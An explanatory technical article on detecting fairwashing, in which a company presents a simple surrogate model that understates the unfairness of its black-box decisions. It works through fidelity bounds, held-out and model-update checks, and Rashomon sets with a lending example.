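# Detecting fairwashing by auditing the fidelity of global surrogate explanations

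## Surrogate explanations, fairwashing and what an auditor can see

Fairwashing means promoting the false impression that a machine learning model respects some ethical value, most often fairness between groups of people. Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues (2019) defined the term this way in *Fairwashing*, which considers companies that must explain decisions made by a model too complex to read. For example, a bank may decide on loans with a deep neural network whose calculations no customer can follow. The bank therefore explains its lending with a far simpler model, perhaps half a page of if-then rules, that reaches the same decision for most applicants. There are usually many such models, and some treat men and women, or different ethnic groups, more evenly than others. A bank that discriminates can search for one that looks fair and present it as the explanation. An auditor then has to work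 out whether that explanation accurately describes the bank's lending or hides discrimination.

### The black box, the surrogate and two measurements

A black box is a model that makes real decisions and whose inner workings the auditor cannot see. Some models are too complex to follow. A random forest, for example, decides each case by a vote among many decision trees, and a person who reads the trees one by one learns little about the vote. Companies may also keep a model confidential because they regard it as valuable property.

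A surrogate is a simple, readable model that a company offers as an explanation of the whole black box. It may be a small decision tree, a logistic regression (which gives each attribute a weight) or a rule list (a sequence of if-then rules in which the first rule that fits a person determines the decision). Papers also call it an "interpretable model" or an "explanation model". Because it covers every applicant, it is a global explanation. Local explanations account for one decision at a time. Popoola and Sheppard (2026) note in their survey, *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, that a company can make LIME and SHAP, the best-known tools for local explanations, produce misleading ones.

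To fit a surrogate, the company records the black box's decision about each person in a dataset and trains the simple model to reproduce those decisions. Each decision counts as the correct answer in training, even if the black box misjudged the person, for example by rejecting an applicant who would have repaid the loan.

Fidelity measures how well the surrogate has learned its lesson. It is the share of people for whom the surrogate gives the same decision as the black box. Write $B(x)$ for the black box's decision on a person with data $x$, and $I(x)$ for the surrogate's, with 1 for approval and 0 for rejection. Over a set of $N$ people,

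$$\text{fidelity}(I) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}[\,I(x_i) = B(x_i)\,],$$

where the bracket counts 1 if the two decisions agree and 0 if they differ.

The parity gap measures how unevenly a model treats two groups. It is the difference between their rates of favourable decisions. If $A$ is the sensitive attribute, such as gender, with the values 0 and 1, the black box's gap is

$$\Delta_B = P(B = 1 \mid A = 0) - P(B = 1 \mid A = 1),$$

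and the surrogate's gap $\Delta_I$ has the same form with $I$ in place of $B$. A model with a gap of zero satisfies what the fairness literature calls demographic parity. Aïvodji and colleagues drop the sign and report only the size of the difference; with the sign, the number also shows which group has the advantage.

Demographic parity is a crude definition of fairness because it ignores whether the groups differ in ways that matter to the decision. Shamsabadi, Yaghini and colleagues, in *Washing The Unwashable*, give a practical reason for using it in audits anyway. Several other measures compare a model's decisions with the truth, such as who actually repaid a loan, and neither the complainants nor the auditor would have that information in a realistic audit. It would also make no sense to treat the black box's own decisions as the truth when the black box is suspected of being unfair.

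### Fitting a surrogate that looks fair

An honest surrogate is one that a company fits only to agree with the black box as often as possible. In symbols, the company looks for the simple model $I$ with the highest fidelity and asks for nothing else. A fairwashed surrogate is one that the company chooses on purpose so that its parity gap is smaller than the black box's. The usual way to state this is as the same search with a limit attached:

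$$\text{maximise } \text{fidelity}(I) \quad \text{subject to} \quad |\Delta_I| \le \varepsilon, \qquad \text{where } \varepsilon < |\Delta_B|.$$

The company computes both quantities on the suing set, which consists of the people who demand an explanation, their data and the decisions they received. It also picks $\varepsilon$, the limit on the surrogate's gap. A limit just below the black box's own gap requires the surrogate to show slightly less discrimination than the black box, and a limit of zero requires it to show none. A dishonest company needs high fidelity as much as an honest one does, because an explanation that contradicts most of the decisions the complainants received would convince nobody.

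Aïvodji and colleagues wrote an algorithm for the purpose and named it LaundryML. It produces rule lists and builds on an existing program, CORELS, which finds the rule list with the lowest total of errors and length. LaundryML adds the parity gap to the total, so that the program minimises

$$(1-\beta)\cdot \text{error} + \beta \cdot |\Delta_I| + \lambda K.$$

The error is the share of people on whom the rule list and the black box disagree, which is one minus fidelity. $K$ is the number of rules, and $\lambda$ is a penalty per rule that keeps the list short enough to read. The weight $\beta$, between 0 and 1, represents how much the company cares about looking fair. With $\beta = 0$, the parity gap drops out and the program fits an honest surrogate. LaundryML penalizes the parity gap instead of capping it as the general definition does, but the purpose is the same.

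Each search yields one rule list. LaundryML takes the best list, removes one of that list's conditions from the set it may use, and searches again. It repeats this for the other conditions, then for the new lists, until it has a stock of different rule lists. The company can pick whichever suits it, by their scores or by how reasonable the rules sound.

The researchers tested the method on two public datasets. Adult Income contains records of 32,561 people from the 1994 US census. The task is to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year, and the sensitive attribute is gender. ProPublica Recidivism covers 6,167 offenders in Florida from 2013 and 2014. The task is to predict who will reoffend within two years, and the sensitive attribute is race. The researchers split each dataset into three parts. They trained a random forest on the first part to serve as the black box, applied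 it to the second, which served as the suing set, and kept the third for testing. Then they ran LaundryML with six values of $\beta$ and two of $\lambda$, producing 50 rule lists each time. They kept the lists whose gap was at most half the black box's and chose the most faithful.

On Adult Income, the black box had a parity gap of 0.13 on the suing set, while the chosen rule list had a gap of 0.058 and agreed with the black box on 90.8% of the people. On ProPublica Recidivism, the gap fell from 0.17 to 0.080, with a fidelity of 74.8%. The researchers ran FairML, an auditing tool that ranks attributes by their influence on a model's decisions, on the black boxes and the chosen surrogates. Gender dropped from second place to last on Adult Income, and race dropped from fifth to thirteenth on ProPublica Recidivism. An auditor who used a standard tool to examine only the surrogate would have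 found little to object to.

The Adult Income result is the more alarming of the two. Its rule list is wrong about fewer than one person in ten, whereas a list that gets a quarter of the decisions wrong is a poor explanation, and an auditor might turn it down for that reason alone. Aïvodji and colleagues say that fairwashing requires "high" fidelity and a "significantly lower" gap, but they don't fix a number for either, so telling a successful disguise from a bad explanation remains a matter of judgement. Their headline figures also compare the rule list with the black box. An honest rule list of the same length might itself have shown a gap below 0.13, so we can't tell from this comparison how much of the fall came from the fairness term. The term clearly had an effect, because in the rest of the experiment the gaps of the rule lists shrank as $\beta$ rose, and fidelity fell with them.

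LaundryML also found usable rule lists when the black box was a support vector machine, a gradient-boosted ensemble of trees or a neural network, and when the researchers replaced demographic parity with other group fairness measures. A local version, which explains one rejection at a time, did even better. For every rejected woman the researchers tried it on in the Adult Income suing set, it found a rule list that agreed with her rejection and had a parity gap of zero among the people most similar to her.

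### The audit

Shamsabadi and colleagues describe how an auditor would encounter such a surrogate. A company uses a black-box model to make decisions about its users. Some users suspect that the decisions depended on their gender or ethnicity, so they send an auditor their data and the decisions they received. The auditor demands an explanation, and the company supplies a surrogate. The auditor runs the surrogate on the users' data, compares its decisions with the ones the users received, and has to judge whether the company chose the surrogate to mislead.

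The auditor therefore has the complainants' attributes, including the group each belongs to, the black box's decisions about them, and the surrogate, which can give a decision on anyone. The auditor can use these to compute the surrogate's fidelity and parity gap on the suing set. The company keeps the black box itself, its training data, the decisions about everyone who did not complain, and any other surrogates it fitted and put aside. The auditor can also compute the black box's parity gap among the complainants, but people who complain may differ from those who do not, so this gap may not match the gap among all applicants. The gap can differ even between random subsets of one dataset. The random forest that Aïvodji and colleagues trained on Adult Income had a gap of 0.13 on the suing set and 0.18 on the test set.

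Since the surrogate is readable, the auditor can also check whether its rules use the sensitive attribute. Its absence proves little, because a model can treat two groups very differently without using group membership, through attributes that correlate with it, such as occupation or address. A dishonest bank would also want to show the auditor a surrogate that uses only seemingly harmless attributes.

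The company knows who is asking, so it can fit the surrogate to the suing set, person by person, before it answers. Shamsabadi and colleagues also assume that the decisions the auditor sees are the ones the black box really made.

European Union law does not explicitly require a global surrogate, but several duties could lead a company to offer one. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in fully automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects. In 2023 the Court of Justice held, in a case about the German credit bureau SCHUFA, that a credit score counts as such a decision where a third party draws strongly on it, as Mondaq summarises the ruling. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Automated credit assessment* (2025), a press release on a later Austrian case, adds that the company must describe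 the procedure and principles it actually applied, that handing over an algorithm is not enough, and that a company claiming trade secrecy must show the material to an authority or court. The explanation must concern the individual's own result, so a surrogate is only one possible form for it. The Viennese court that referred the case was concerned about how anyone would check the explanation. Its expert wanted the company to release a year's worth of other scores for comparison, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). In October 2026 Germany's highest civil court rejected SCHUFA's blanket claim of trade secrecy, required it to explain how it weighs each type of data, and sent four cases back to a court in Dresden, as Rijo (2026) reports in *SCHUFA loses blanket trade secret defence at Germany's top civil court*. The AI Act's *Article 86*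 creates a separate right to an explanation of decisions that rest on high-risk AI systems, including those that score people's creditworthiness, which are Leaseurope's concern. This right was originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. A later amendment, the Digital Omnibus, postpones the rules for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, but according to SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* the delay covers Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III. Article 86 is elsewhere in the Act, so its date appears unchanged, but the provisions that define a high-risk system are among those postponed, so it is unclear whether the right can be used yet.

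### A worked example

Suppose 1,000 people apply to a lender, 500 from group 0 and 500 from group 1. The black box approves 300 people in group 0 (60%) and 200 in group 1 (40%), so the parity gap is 0.20. All 1,000 applicants join the complaint, so they form the suing set. The auditor asks the lender for a surrogate.

Two more rates help describe the surrogate the lender might send. Within one group, the T rate is the share of people approved by the black box whom the surrogate also approves, and the F rate is the share of people rejected by the black box whom the surrogate approves. A perfect copy of the black box would have a T rate of 1 and an F rate of 0.

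An honest lender fits its surrogate for fidelity alone and gets a T rate of 0.88 and an F rate of 0.12 in both groups. A dishonest lender fits its surrogate with the parity gap constrained to zero. The table shows how many people each model approves.

| | Black box | Honest surrogate | Fairwashed surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 0, among the 300 the black box approves | 300 | 264 | 245 |
| Group 0, among the 200 the black box rejects | 0 | 24 | 5 |
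| Group 0, all 500 | 300 | 288 | 250 |
| Group 1, among the 200 the black box approves | 200 | 176 | 195 |
| Group 1, among the 300 the black box rejects | 0 | 36 | 55 |
| Group 1, all 500 | 200 | 212 | 250 |
| Parity gap | 0.20 | 0.152 | 0 |
| Fidelity, overall and in each group | 1 | 0.88 | 0.88 |

Each surrogate disagrees with the black box about 120 people, 60 in each group, so both have a fidelity of 0.88 overall and within each group. They differ in the direction of their disagreements. In group 0, the honest surrogate turns 36 approvals into rejections and 24 rejections into approvals, a net loss of 12 approvals. In group 1 these counts are reversed, for a net gain of 12. Nearly all of the fairwashed surrogate's disagreements narrow the gap in approvals between the groups. In group 0 it turns 55 approvals into rejections and only 5 rejections into approvals, and in group 1 the counts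 are again reversed. It therefore shows 250 approvals in each group, 50 fewer than the black box gave group 0 and 50 more than it gave group 1, although the applicants' real decisions are unchanged.

These two surrogates have the same error, 0.12. If they also have the same number of rules, they score equally under LaundryML's formula when $\beta$ is zero, and the fairwashed one scores better for any $\beta$ above zero.

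These figures are simplified. In practice, even a surrogate that a company fits honestly will seldom have exactly the same T and F rates in two groups, and the complainants will seldom include every applicant.

### Unfairness, understatement and intent

Three questions about the lender are easy to confuse: whether its black-box model is unfair, whether the surrogate understates that unfairness, and whether the lender intended this.

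Whether a lender is unfair depends on its real decisions, whatever explanation it gives for them. In the example, the gap of 0.20 is in the lender's decisions about 1,000 people, and it would be the same if the lender had never supplied a surrogate. Whether a gap of that size is wrongful depends on the standard that the law or the auditor applies. Shamsabadi and colleagues point out that researchers have many definitions of fairness, that some of these cannot hold at the same time, and that regulators tolerate small gaps in practice. A lender with an entirely honest surrogate may still discriminate, and the surrogate may show that it does.

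Understatement is a matter of comparing two gaps. Shamsabadi and colleagues subtract the surrogate's gap from the black box's and call the result the fairwashing violation, $\Delta_B - \Delta_I$. For the fairwashed surrogate in the example it is 0.20. For the honest one it is 0.048, and the reason it is not zero is worth following, because it stands in the way of any simple test. If the black box approves a share $p$ of a group, a surrogate with rates $T$ and $F$ approves the share $Tp + F(1-p)$ of that group. When $T$ and $F$ are the same in both groups, subtracting one group's share from the other's leaves

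$$\Delta_I = (T - F)\,\Delta_B.$$

In the example, $T - F$ is 0.76, so the model's approval gap of 0.20 shrinks to 0.152 in the surrogate. The surrogate's error rates are the same for both groups, but the group with more approvals has more that can be changed to rejections, and the group with more rejections has more that can be changed to approvals. The errors therefore bring the two approval rates closer together. A surrogate simple enough to read will make some errors, so a lender can fit one in good faith and still understate the gap.

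An explanation can also make a model look less fair than it is. Ferry, Aïvodji and colleagues (2023), in *SoK*, a survey of work on fairness, interpretability and privacy, cite research in which explanations of a fair model wrongly appeared to rely on sensitive attributes. An honest surrogate may likewise exaggerate a black box's gap if its mistakes fall unevenly across groups. Because a company has no reason to choose such a surrogate on purpose, Shamsabadi and colleagues exclude this case by assuming that the violation is never negative.

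The literature is imprecise about intent, which concerns how the company arrived at its surrogate. The 2019 definition describes fairwashing as promoting a false perception, which sounds deliberate. Shamsabadi and colleagues count any understatement as a "violation", but they distinguish involuntary understatement, a side effect of imperfect fidelity, from the kind a company produces by limiting the gap. Popoola and Sheppard treat fairwashing as a structural risk in all explanations fitted to a finished model, whereas earlier surveys had treated it as an attack. They are right that understatement can occur without intent. But in the example, the structure accounts for a shortfall of 0.048, and it does not explain why 55 of the 60 disagreements in group 0 go against the applicants while 55 of the 60 in group 1 go in their favour.

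The auditor has no direct evidence of intent, since it can't see the formula the company minimised or the surrogates the company discarded. It can only reason backwards from the surrogate it was given and ask whether an honest fit to the same decisions would plausibly have produced it. Even a full record of the fitting might not establish intent. A company could fit ten surrogates for fidelity alone, with no fairness term in any of them, and send the auditor the one with the smallest fairness gap. The company would have fitted all ten honestly but still chosen its explanation to mislead.

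## Checking overall fidelity, on new people and after a model update

An auditor who can't see how a company chose its surrogate can still check how well the surrogate matches the real decisions. The auditor might reject any surrogate below a minimum fidelity, recompute fidelity on people the company did not use to fit the surrogate, or recompute it after the company replaces its black box with a newer version. All of these checks can miss fairwashing. A surrogate has to depart from the real decisions to hide a parity gap, but often by no more than an honest surrogate does, so its fidelity may not be noticeably lower.

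### The least disagreement that hides a gap

Suppose a company wants to hide an amount $g$ of its parity gap, so that $g = \Delta_B - \Delta_I$. Let $d_0$ and $d_1$ be the shares of group 0 and group 1 on whom the surrogate and the black box disagree. Each disagreement changes one person's decision, so the surrogate's approval rate in a group can differ from the black box's by at most that group's share of disagreements. The two shares together must therefore be at least $g$. If the groups make up shares $w_0$ and $w_1$ of the population, and $\alpha$ is the smaller of the two, then

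$$1 - \text{fidelity}(I) = w_0 d_0 + w_1 d_1 \;\ge\; \alpha\,(d_0 + d_1) \;\ge\; \alpha\, g.$$

The surrogate reaches this minimum if all its disagreements with the black box narrow the gap and fall in the smaller group (or in either group, if they are equal in size). The lender with 1,000 applicants has a gap of 0.20. A surrogate that rejects 100 of the 300 people the black box approves in group 0, and otherwise copies the black box, approves 200 in each group. Its gap is zero and its fidelity is 90%. The honest surrogate in this example has a fidelity of 88%, so an auditor who required 90% would reject the honest lender and accept the dishonest one.

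Hiding a gap requires even less disagreement with the original model when one group is small. With the same gap of 0.20, a surrogate that shows no gap can reach 94% fidelity if the smaller group is 30% of the population, and 98% if it is 10%. Hiding only half the gap halves the minimum disagreement.

The same arithmetic appeared earlier in research on fair classification, as a limit on accuracy. The labels there are true outcomes, such as whether a borrower repaid, and the question is how much accuracy a model must lose to treat two groups evenly. *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations* (2019) proves that if a classifier satisfies demographic parity, its error rates in the two groups must add up to at least the difference between the groups' true rates. Žliobaitė (2015), in *On the relation between accuracy and fairness in binary classification*, gives the formula for overall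 accuracy, building on work by Kamiran, Calders and Pechenizkiy from 2010. The best possible accuracy falls by $\min(\alpha, 1-\alpha)$ times the amount of gap removed, where $\alpha$ here is the favoured group's share. *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* (2024) finds the fairest models a firm could adopt with the same construction, which starts from a perfect classifier and switches decisions in one group or the other until the selection rates are equal. If the black box's decisions replace the true outcomes, these results show how much fidelity a surrogate must lose to look fairer than the black box.

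An auditor could make a gap somewhat harder to hide by also requiring the surrogate to approve as many people overall as the black box does. The company then has to take approvals from one group and give the same number to the other, which raises the minimum disagreement from $\alpha g$ to $2\alpha(1-\alpha)g$. For a group that makes up 10% of the population, this minimum nearly doubles, but a surrogate that hides a gap of 0.20 can still reach 96.4% fidelity. For groups of equal size, the minimum does not change.

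These ceilings apply to a model that can single out any individual. A readable surrogate can only change decisions for people who share a trait that its rules mention, and it will get other decisions wrong in the process. But an honest surrogate gets decisions wrong too, and the company can shift these unavoidable errors toward ones that narrow the gap. In the fairwashed surrogate of the worked example, 110 of the 120 disagreements narrow the gap and 10 widen it, which leaves the net 100 that the lender needs. The lender therefore does not lose 10 points of fidelity on top of the 12 that the honest surrogate loses.

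The inequality also helps the auditor, because fidelity limits how much a company can hide. A surrogate with fidelity $f$ can understate the gap by at most $(1-f)/\alpha$. If the groups are equal in size, it can understate the gap by up to 0.04 at 98% fidelity and up to 0.24 at 88%. For a group of 10%, the limit is 0.20 even at 98% fidelity. When both groups are large, very high fidelity is therefore good evidence that the surrogate does not greatly understate the gap, but simple surrogates rarely reach such fidelity.

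### How much fidelity a disguise costs in practice

In *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing* (2021), Aïvodji and co-authors measured how much fidelity explanations lose in practice when they are fairwashed. They used four datasets: Adult Income; COMPAS, the recidivism data from the 2019 experiments; Default Credit, on whether credit-card customers will fail to pay; and Marketing, on whether a bank's customers will accept an offer. On each dataset, they trained a deep neural network, a random forest and two boosted tree ensembles (AdaBoost and XGBoost) as black boxes. They explained each black box with logistic regressions, decision trees and rule lists.

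The researchers also repeated everything for four fairness measures, making 192 combinations. One measure was demographic parity, and the other three compare errors. Equal opportunity compares the groups' approval rates among people whose correct label is approval, predictive equality compares them among people whose correct label is rejection, and equalized odds does both. For each combination, the researchers put 67% of the data into a training set for the black box, 16.5% into the suing set and 16.5% into a held-out set. They averaged the results over ten such splits. Fitting one fairwashed surrogate for one limit on the gap took about five minutes on an ordinary processor.

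The table shows the results for demographic parity. Each cell gives two ranges over the four black boxes, the first for surrogates with half the black box's gap and the second for surrogates fitted without a fairness limit. The second range follows from the percentage differences the researchers reported.

| Dataset | Black boxes' parity gap on the suing set | Logistic regression: fairwashed / honest | Decision tree: fairwashed / honest | Rule list: fairwashed / honest |
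|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult Income | 0.16–0.17 | 92–94% / 94–95% | 89–91% / 90–92% | 86–87% / 86–87% |
| COMPAS | 0.24–0.28 | 81–84% / 93–94% | 87–89% / 92–97% | 83–85% / 90–91% |
| Default Credit | 0.02–0.03 | 91–94% / 88–92% | 95–97% / 97–99% | 95–98% / 96–99% |
| Marketing | 0.09–0.10 | 96–97% / 97–98% | 96–98% / 97–98% | 94–96% / 95–97% |

Across all four fairness measures, the logistic regressions that at least halved the black box's unfairness kept a fidelity above 92% on Adult Income, 96% on Marketing, 90% on Default Credit and 81% on COMPAS. Fidelity fell even less for the error-based measures. On COMPAS, the logistic regressions that halved unfairness on any of these measures had a fidelity of 93 to 94%, within about 0.2% of the honest ones.

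Adult Income is the most worrying case for a fidelity threshold. The fairwashed logistic regressions agreed with their black boxes more often than any of the honest decision trees or rule lists. A minimum fidelity of 90% would have accepted all of those regressions and rejected every honest rule list. Setting a separate threshold for each type of surrogate would not fully solve the problem, because the best fairwashed regression on Adult Income, at 93.8%, scored slightly higher than an honest one fitted to a different black box. Shamsabadi and colleagues also reject fidelity as a test, because honest surrogates are imperfect too.

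The COMPAS results are more encouraging. The black boxes had a large gap there, and halving it lowered the logistic regressions' fidelity by about a tenth or more. The theoretical minimum loss is much smaller. Halving a gap of 0.28 requires a surrogate to disagree with the black box on at most 7% of people, whatever the groups' relative sizes, so much of the loss comes from the surrogates' limited flexibility. When the researchers hid more of the gap, by limiting the surrogate's to 0.03, the fidelity of logistic regressions fell to about 70%. An auditor who knew that an honest logistic regression scores 93% on these decisions would have good reason to question one that scores 70%, or even 82%.

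We can learn little about fairwashing from the impressive-looking Default Credit figures, because the black boxes there had a gap of only two or three percentage points to begin with. The fairwashed logistic regressions were also 2 to 3% more faithful than the honest ones, which is odd because a fit under an extra constraint cannot beat the most faithful regression available on the same people. The honest baseline was therefore probably not the best one possible. A company that fits an honest surrogate carelessly can thus look worse on a fidelity check than one that fits a fairwashed surrogate well.

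Later proposals for detecting fairwashing mostly examine more than overall fidelity. The 2021 paper goes on to consider the range of fairness among equally faithful surrogates, and suggests that a surrogate's fidelity may be low in some subgroups. *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) describes both approaches as detection strategies and adds that no strategy can eliminate fairwashing in general.

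### Fidelity on new people

Since the company knows who is complaining, its surrogate might look fair and faithful on those people but match the model poorly on others. If so, an auditor could detect this by recomputing the surrogate's fidelity on a held-out set.

In the 2021 experiments this mostly didn't happen. The researchers fitted each surrogate on the suing set at several limits on the gap, then plotted fidelity against unfairness for both that set and the held-out set. The trade-off looked similar on both, and only a fraction of cases showed a clear drop. A company could therefore reuse the same surrogate to justify later unfair decisions about people who had not yet complained when the company fitted it. The researchers conclude that fairwashing will be hard to detect in practice.

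The result is less surprising if we see the company's task as ordinary fair classification, with the black box's decisions as the labels. People have long built fair classifiers to use on new applicants, and the methods would be worthless if the fairness achieved in training did not carry over to them. The mathematics is the same whether the labels record who repaid a loan or whom a bank chose to approve.

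In Žliobaitė's example on Adult Income, a logistic regression without access to gender was trained on one half of the data. On the other half, it had a gap of 0.176 and an accuracy of 84.9%. Žliobaitė then edited the training labels, turning the lowest-ranked men with a positive label into negatives and the same number of the highest-ranked women with a negative label into positives, until the labels showed no gap. A regression trained on the edited labels had a gap of 0.069 and an accuracy of 83.5% on the unedited test half. The gap on people the model had never seen shrank by more than half, while accuracy fell by 1.4 points. A dishonest company could do the same by editing its black box's decisions before fitting the surrogate to them.

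If an honest surrogate and a fairwashed one learn equally regular patterns, both should have about the same fidelity on new people as on the original ones. In the worked example, if another 1,000 people apply to the lender and resemble the first 1,000, the auditor should expect both surrogates to have a fidelity of roughly 88% again.

### When a held-out set helps

Generalisation depends on having enough people to learn from. In the 2021 experiments, even COMPAS, the smallest of the four datasets, had a suing set of about a thousand people, while a real complaint might involve forty.

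Suppose it does, with 20 people in each group, and the black box approved 12 in group 0 and 8 in group 1. The company can close the gap by turning just four of group 0's approvals into rejections. A decision tree with a few extra branches can single out those four by unusual combinations of age, job and length of residence. Hardly any new applicants will fit those branches, so the gap will reappear.

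The effect on fidelity is harder to predict. On the suing set, the four deliberate changes lower fidelity by 10 points. The changed branches rarely apply to new people, so the surrogate makes few deliberate errors, and its fidelity could hold steady even as it stops looking fair. An auditor should therefore recompute the surrogate's parity gap as well as its fidelity. The parity gap is easier to recompute because it requires only new people's attributes, including their group, while fidelity also requires the black box's decisions about them.

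Work on fair classification shows that fairness learned from few people may not hold for new people. According to *Training Well-Generalizing Classifiers for Fairness Metrics and Other Data-Dependent Constraints* (2018), a model that satisfies a fairness constraint on its training data can be expected to violate it slightly on new data from the same population. The violations can be larger when the constrained group is small. In *Optimization with Non-Differentiable Constraints* (2018), one method was trained on Adult Income with a constraint for Black people, but the training data contained only 345 positive examples from that group. The method met the constraint far better than an unconstrained classifier in training and validation, but no better on the test set. In another task, which had 16 regional constraints and little data for some regions, violations were at most 0.095 in training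 but ranged from 0.075 to 0.19 in testing. On the larger datasets, training and test results were much closer.

More recent work found the same pattern in neural networks. *Fairness Overfitting in Machine Learning* (2025) tested several fairness methods on COMPAS with gender as the sensitive attribute, and all of them looked fairer in training than on new data, particularly when they had few training examples. Neural networks can memorise a great deal, but a surrogate has to be simple enough to read, and theory suggests that this simplicity helps a fairwashed surrogate keep looking fair on new people. According to a theorem in *Information-Theoretic Generalization for Adaptive Learning Under Privacy and Fairness Constraints* (2026), a parity gap measured on the fitting data carries over to the population if the fitted model contains little information about those data relative to their number,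 and neither group is vanishingly small. A list of five rules, each chosen from 200 possible conditions with two possible outcomes, can encode about 43 bits, which is too little to memorise much about 1,000 complainants but ample for picking out a few exceptions among 40.

The held-out set must also be fairly large. If the auditor tests a surrogate on 100 new people, 50 from each group, the measured parity gap has a standard error of about 0.10. The auditor could not reliably distinguish a surrogate with no gap from the honest one in the worked example, whose gap is 0.152. With 1,000 people, the standard error falls to about 0.03, which is small enough to tell the two apart.

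Getting the decisions for such a set is a practical problem because the company holds them. The auditor could withhold some complainants' identities until the company has handed over its surrogate, or wait for people who complain later. Either way, the auditor gets decisions that the applicants themselves received, and the company can't fit its surrogate to the list. This would be better than asking the company for decisions about other customers, because the company would then choose the test, or at least know it.

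The company can easily get around a held-out check, though, by fitting the surrogate to every decision it has on record, not only those about the complainants. It can also use the remedy proposed in *Training Well-Generalizing Classifiers for Fairness Metrics and Other Data-Dependent Constraints*, which is to enforce the fairness constraint on a separate validation set so that it holds better on new data. A held-out check therefore has little chance of catching a company that fitted its surrogate properly, though it does catch one that tailored the surrogate to a handful of complainants.

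A drop in fidelity would not by itself prove bad faith either. If an honest company fits a large decision tree to 40 people, the tree will also do worse on the next 40. A parity gap that reappears on new people is more specific evidence, because it shows that the surrogate looked fair only because of who happened to be in the suing set, though the company may not have intended this.

### Fidelity after a model update

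After a company retrains its black-box model, the auditor can compare the old surrogate's predictions with the new model's decisions, in the hope that a surrogate tailored to one model will fit another badly.

The 2021 paper tested something close to this by fitting a fairwashed surrogate to one black box and measuring how well it matched three others trained for the same task. In one case on Adult Income, a logistic regression fitted to the neural network agreed with it on 95% of people. The regression also agreed with the other black boxes, whose decisions were not used to fit it, on 94%, 95% and 93% of people.

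Such transfer follows from how similar the black boxes are. A surrogate can disagree with the new model about a person only if it disagreed with the old one or the two models disagree with each other. So if the surrogate has fidelity $f$ to the old black box, and the two black boxes agree on a share $q$ of people,

$$\text{fidelity to the new black box} \;\ge\; f + q - 1.$$

Any two of the four black boxes on Adult Income agreed on 95 or 96% of people. A surrogate with 92% fidelity to one of them must therefore have at least 87% fidelity to any other. In the experiments, logistic regressions with a parity gap limited to 0.05 had 90 to 92% fidelity across all pairings. Checking fidelity again after a model update therefore does little to expose fairwashing if the update changes few decisions.

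A surrogate's demographic parity gap depends only on its own decisions, so replacing the black box doesn't change how fair the surrogate appears on the same people. The error-based measures did change, because they took the black box's decisions as the correct labels. With a limit of 0.03 on equalized odds, no decision tree fitted to one black box on Adult Income stayed within the limit for any of the others. When the researchers loosened the limit to 0.1, most did. This failure to transfer is of limited use to an auditor who has chosen demographic parity.

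The check has more power when an update makes the discrimination worse. Suppose the lender in the worked example retrains its black box and the gap among the same 1,000 applicants grows from 0.20 to 0.30. A surrogate with no gap must now disagree with at least 15% of the black box's decisions, so the fairwashed surrogate's fidelity must fall from 88% to 85% or lower. The honest surrogate, with its gap of 0.152, could still have a fidelity of up to 92.6%, though its fidelity may well fall too if the update changed many decisions.

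An update can also help a dishonest lender. If the lender quietly reduces the black box's gap to 0.10 after the complaint, a surrogate with no gap can agree with up to 95% of the new decisions. The original surrogate may then fit the new black box better than it fitted the one the applicants complained about. An auditor should therefore keep the original decisions and judge the surrogate against those as well, because they are the decisions the lender was asked to explain.

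## The range of fairness among equally faithful surrogates

A fidelity score describes only the surrogate a company sent, not the others it could have sent. If an auditor knew the smallest and largest parity gaps possible at a given fidelity, they could estimate how far the company's choice of surrogate could have shifted the gap and see where its surrogate falls in that range.

### The Rashomon set

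The Rashomon set contains all models of a given kind that perform almost as well as the best one. The name comes from Kurosawa's film, in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same crime. The statistician Leo Breiman borrowed it for models that fit the same data equally well but imply that different attributes matter.

*Characterizing the risk of fairwashing* applies the idea to surrogates. Let $\mathcal{F}$ be the kind of surrogate, such as all rule lists with at most five rules, and let $L(I)$ be the loss of a surrogate $I$, a number that grows as the surrogate departs from the black box's decisions. If $I^*$ is the best surrogate of that kind, the Rashomon set is

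$$R(\tau) = \{\, I \in \mathcal{F} : L(I) \le (1+\tau)\, L(I^*) \,\}.$$

The tolerance $\tau$ sets how much a surrogate's loss may exceed the best loss, as a fraction of the best loss. The simplest loss is one minus fidelity. With this loss, a tolerance of 0.1 admits every rule list with at least 94.5% fidelity if the best has 95%, and every rule list with at least 67% if the best has 70%. Some researchers therefore add a fixed amount to the best loss instead of multiplying it.

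In the running example, the lender's black box has a parity gap of 0.20. A surrogate with 88% fidelity decides 120 of the 1,000 applicants differently, which can shift the gap by up to 0.24 in either direction. If any kind of surrogate is allowed, its gap can therefore lie anywhere from −0.04, which slightly favours group 1, to 0.44, which is more than twice the black box's gap. The honest surrogate's gap of 0.152 and the fairwashed surrogate's gap of zero are both within this range.

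Equally faithful surrogates can also disagree about individuals. Two surrogates differ on a person only if exactly one of them contradicts the black box. Two surrogates with 88% fidelity can therefore give different decisions on as many as 24% of applicants, if they contradict the black box on different people. *Fairness and Sparsity within Rashomon sets* (Langlade, Ferry and colleagues, 2025) cites a general form of this result by Marx, Calmon and Ustun.

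### How the kind of surrogate narrows the range

Only a surrogate that can single out any individual could reach both ends of the range from −0.04 to 0.44. A readable surrogate must treat applicants alike if they share the traits in its rules. Suppose the lender's surrogate may use only two facts about an applicant: whether they have a high income and whether they own their home. The applicants then fall into four types.

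| Type of applicant | Group 0: approved by the black box, out of all | Group 1: approved by the black box, out of all |
|---|---|---|
| High income, homeowner | 235 of 240 | 145 of 150 |
| Low income, homeowner | 35 of 60 | 15 of 30 |
| High income, tenant | 20 of 30 | 30 of 60 |
| Low income, tenant | 10 of 170 | 10 of 260 |

The surrogate must approve or reject each type as a whole, so there are 16 possible rules. Twelve of them disagree with the black box on at least 480 people. The other four are easy to describe.

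| The surrogate approves people who | Disagreements | Fidelity | Parity gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| have a high income or own their home | 110 | 89% | 0.18 |
| have a high income | 120 | 88% | 0.12 |
| own their home | 120 | 88% | 0.24 |
| have a high income and own their home | 130 | 87% | 0.18 |

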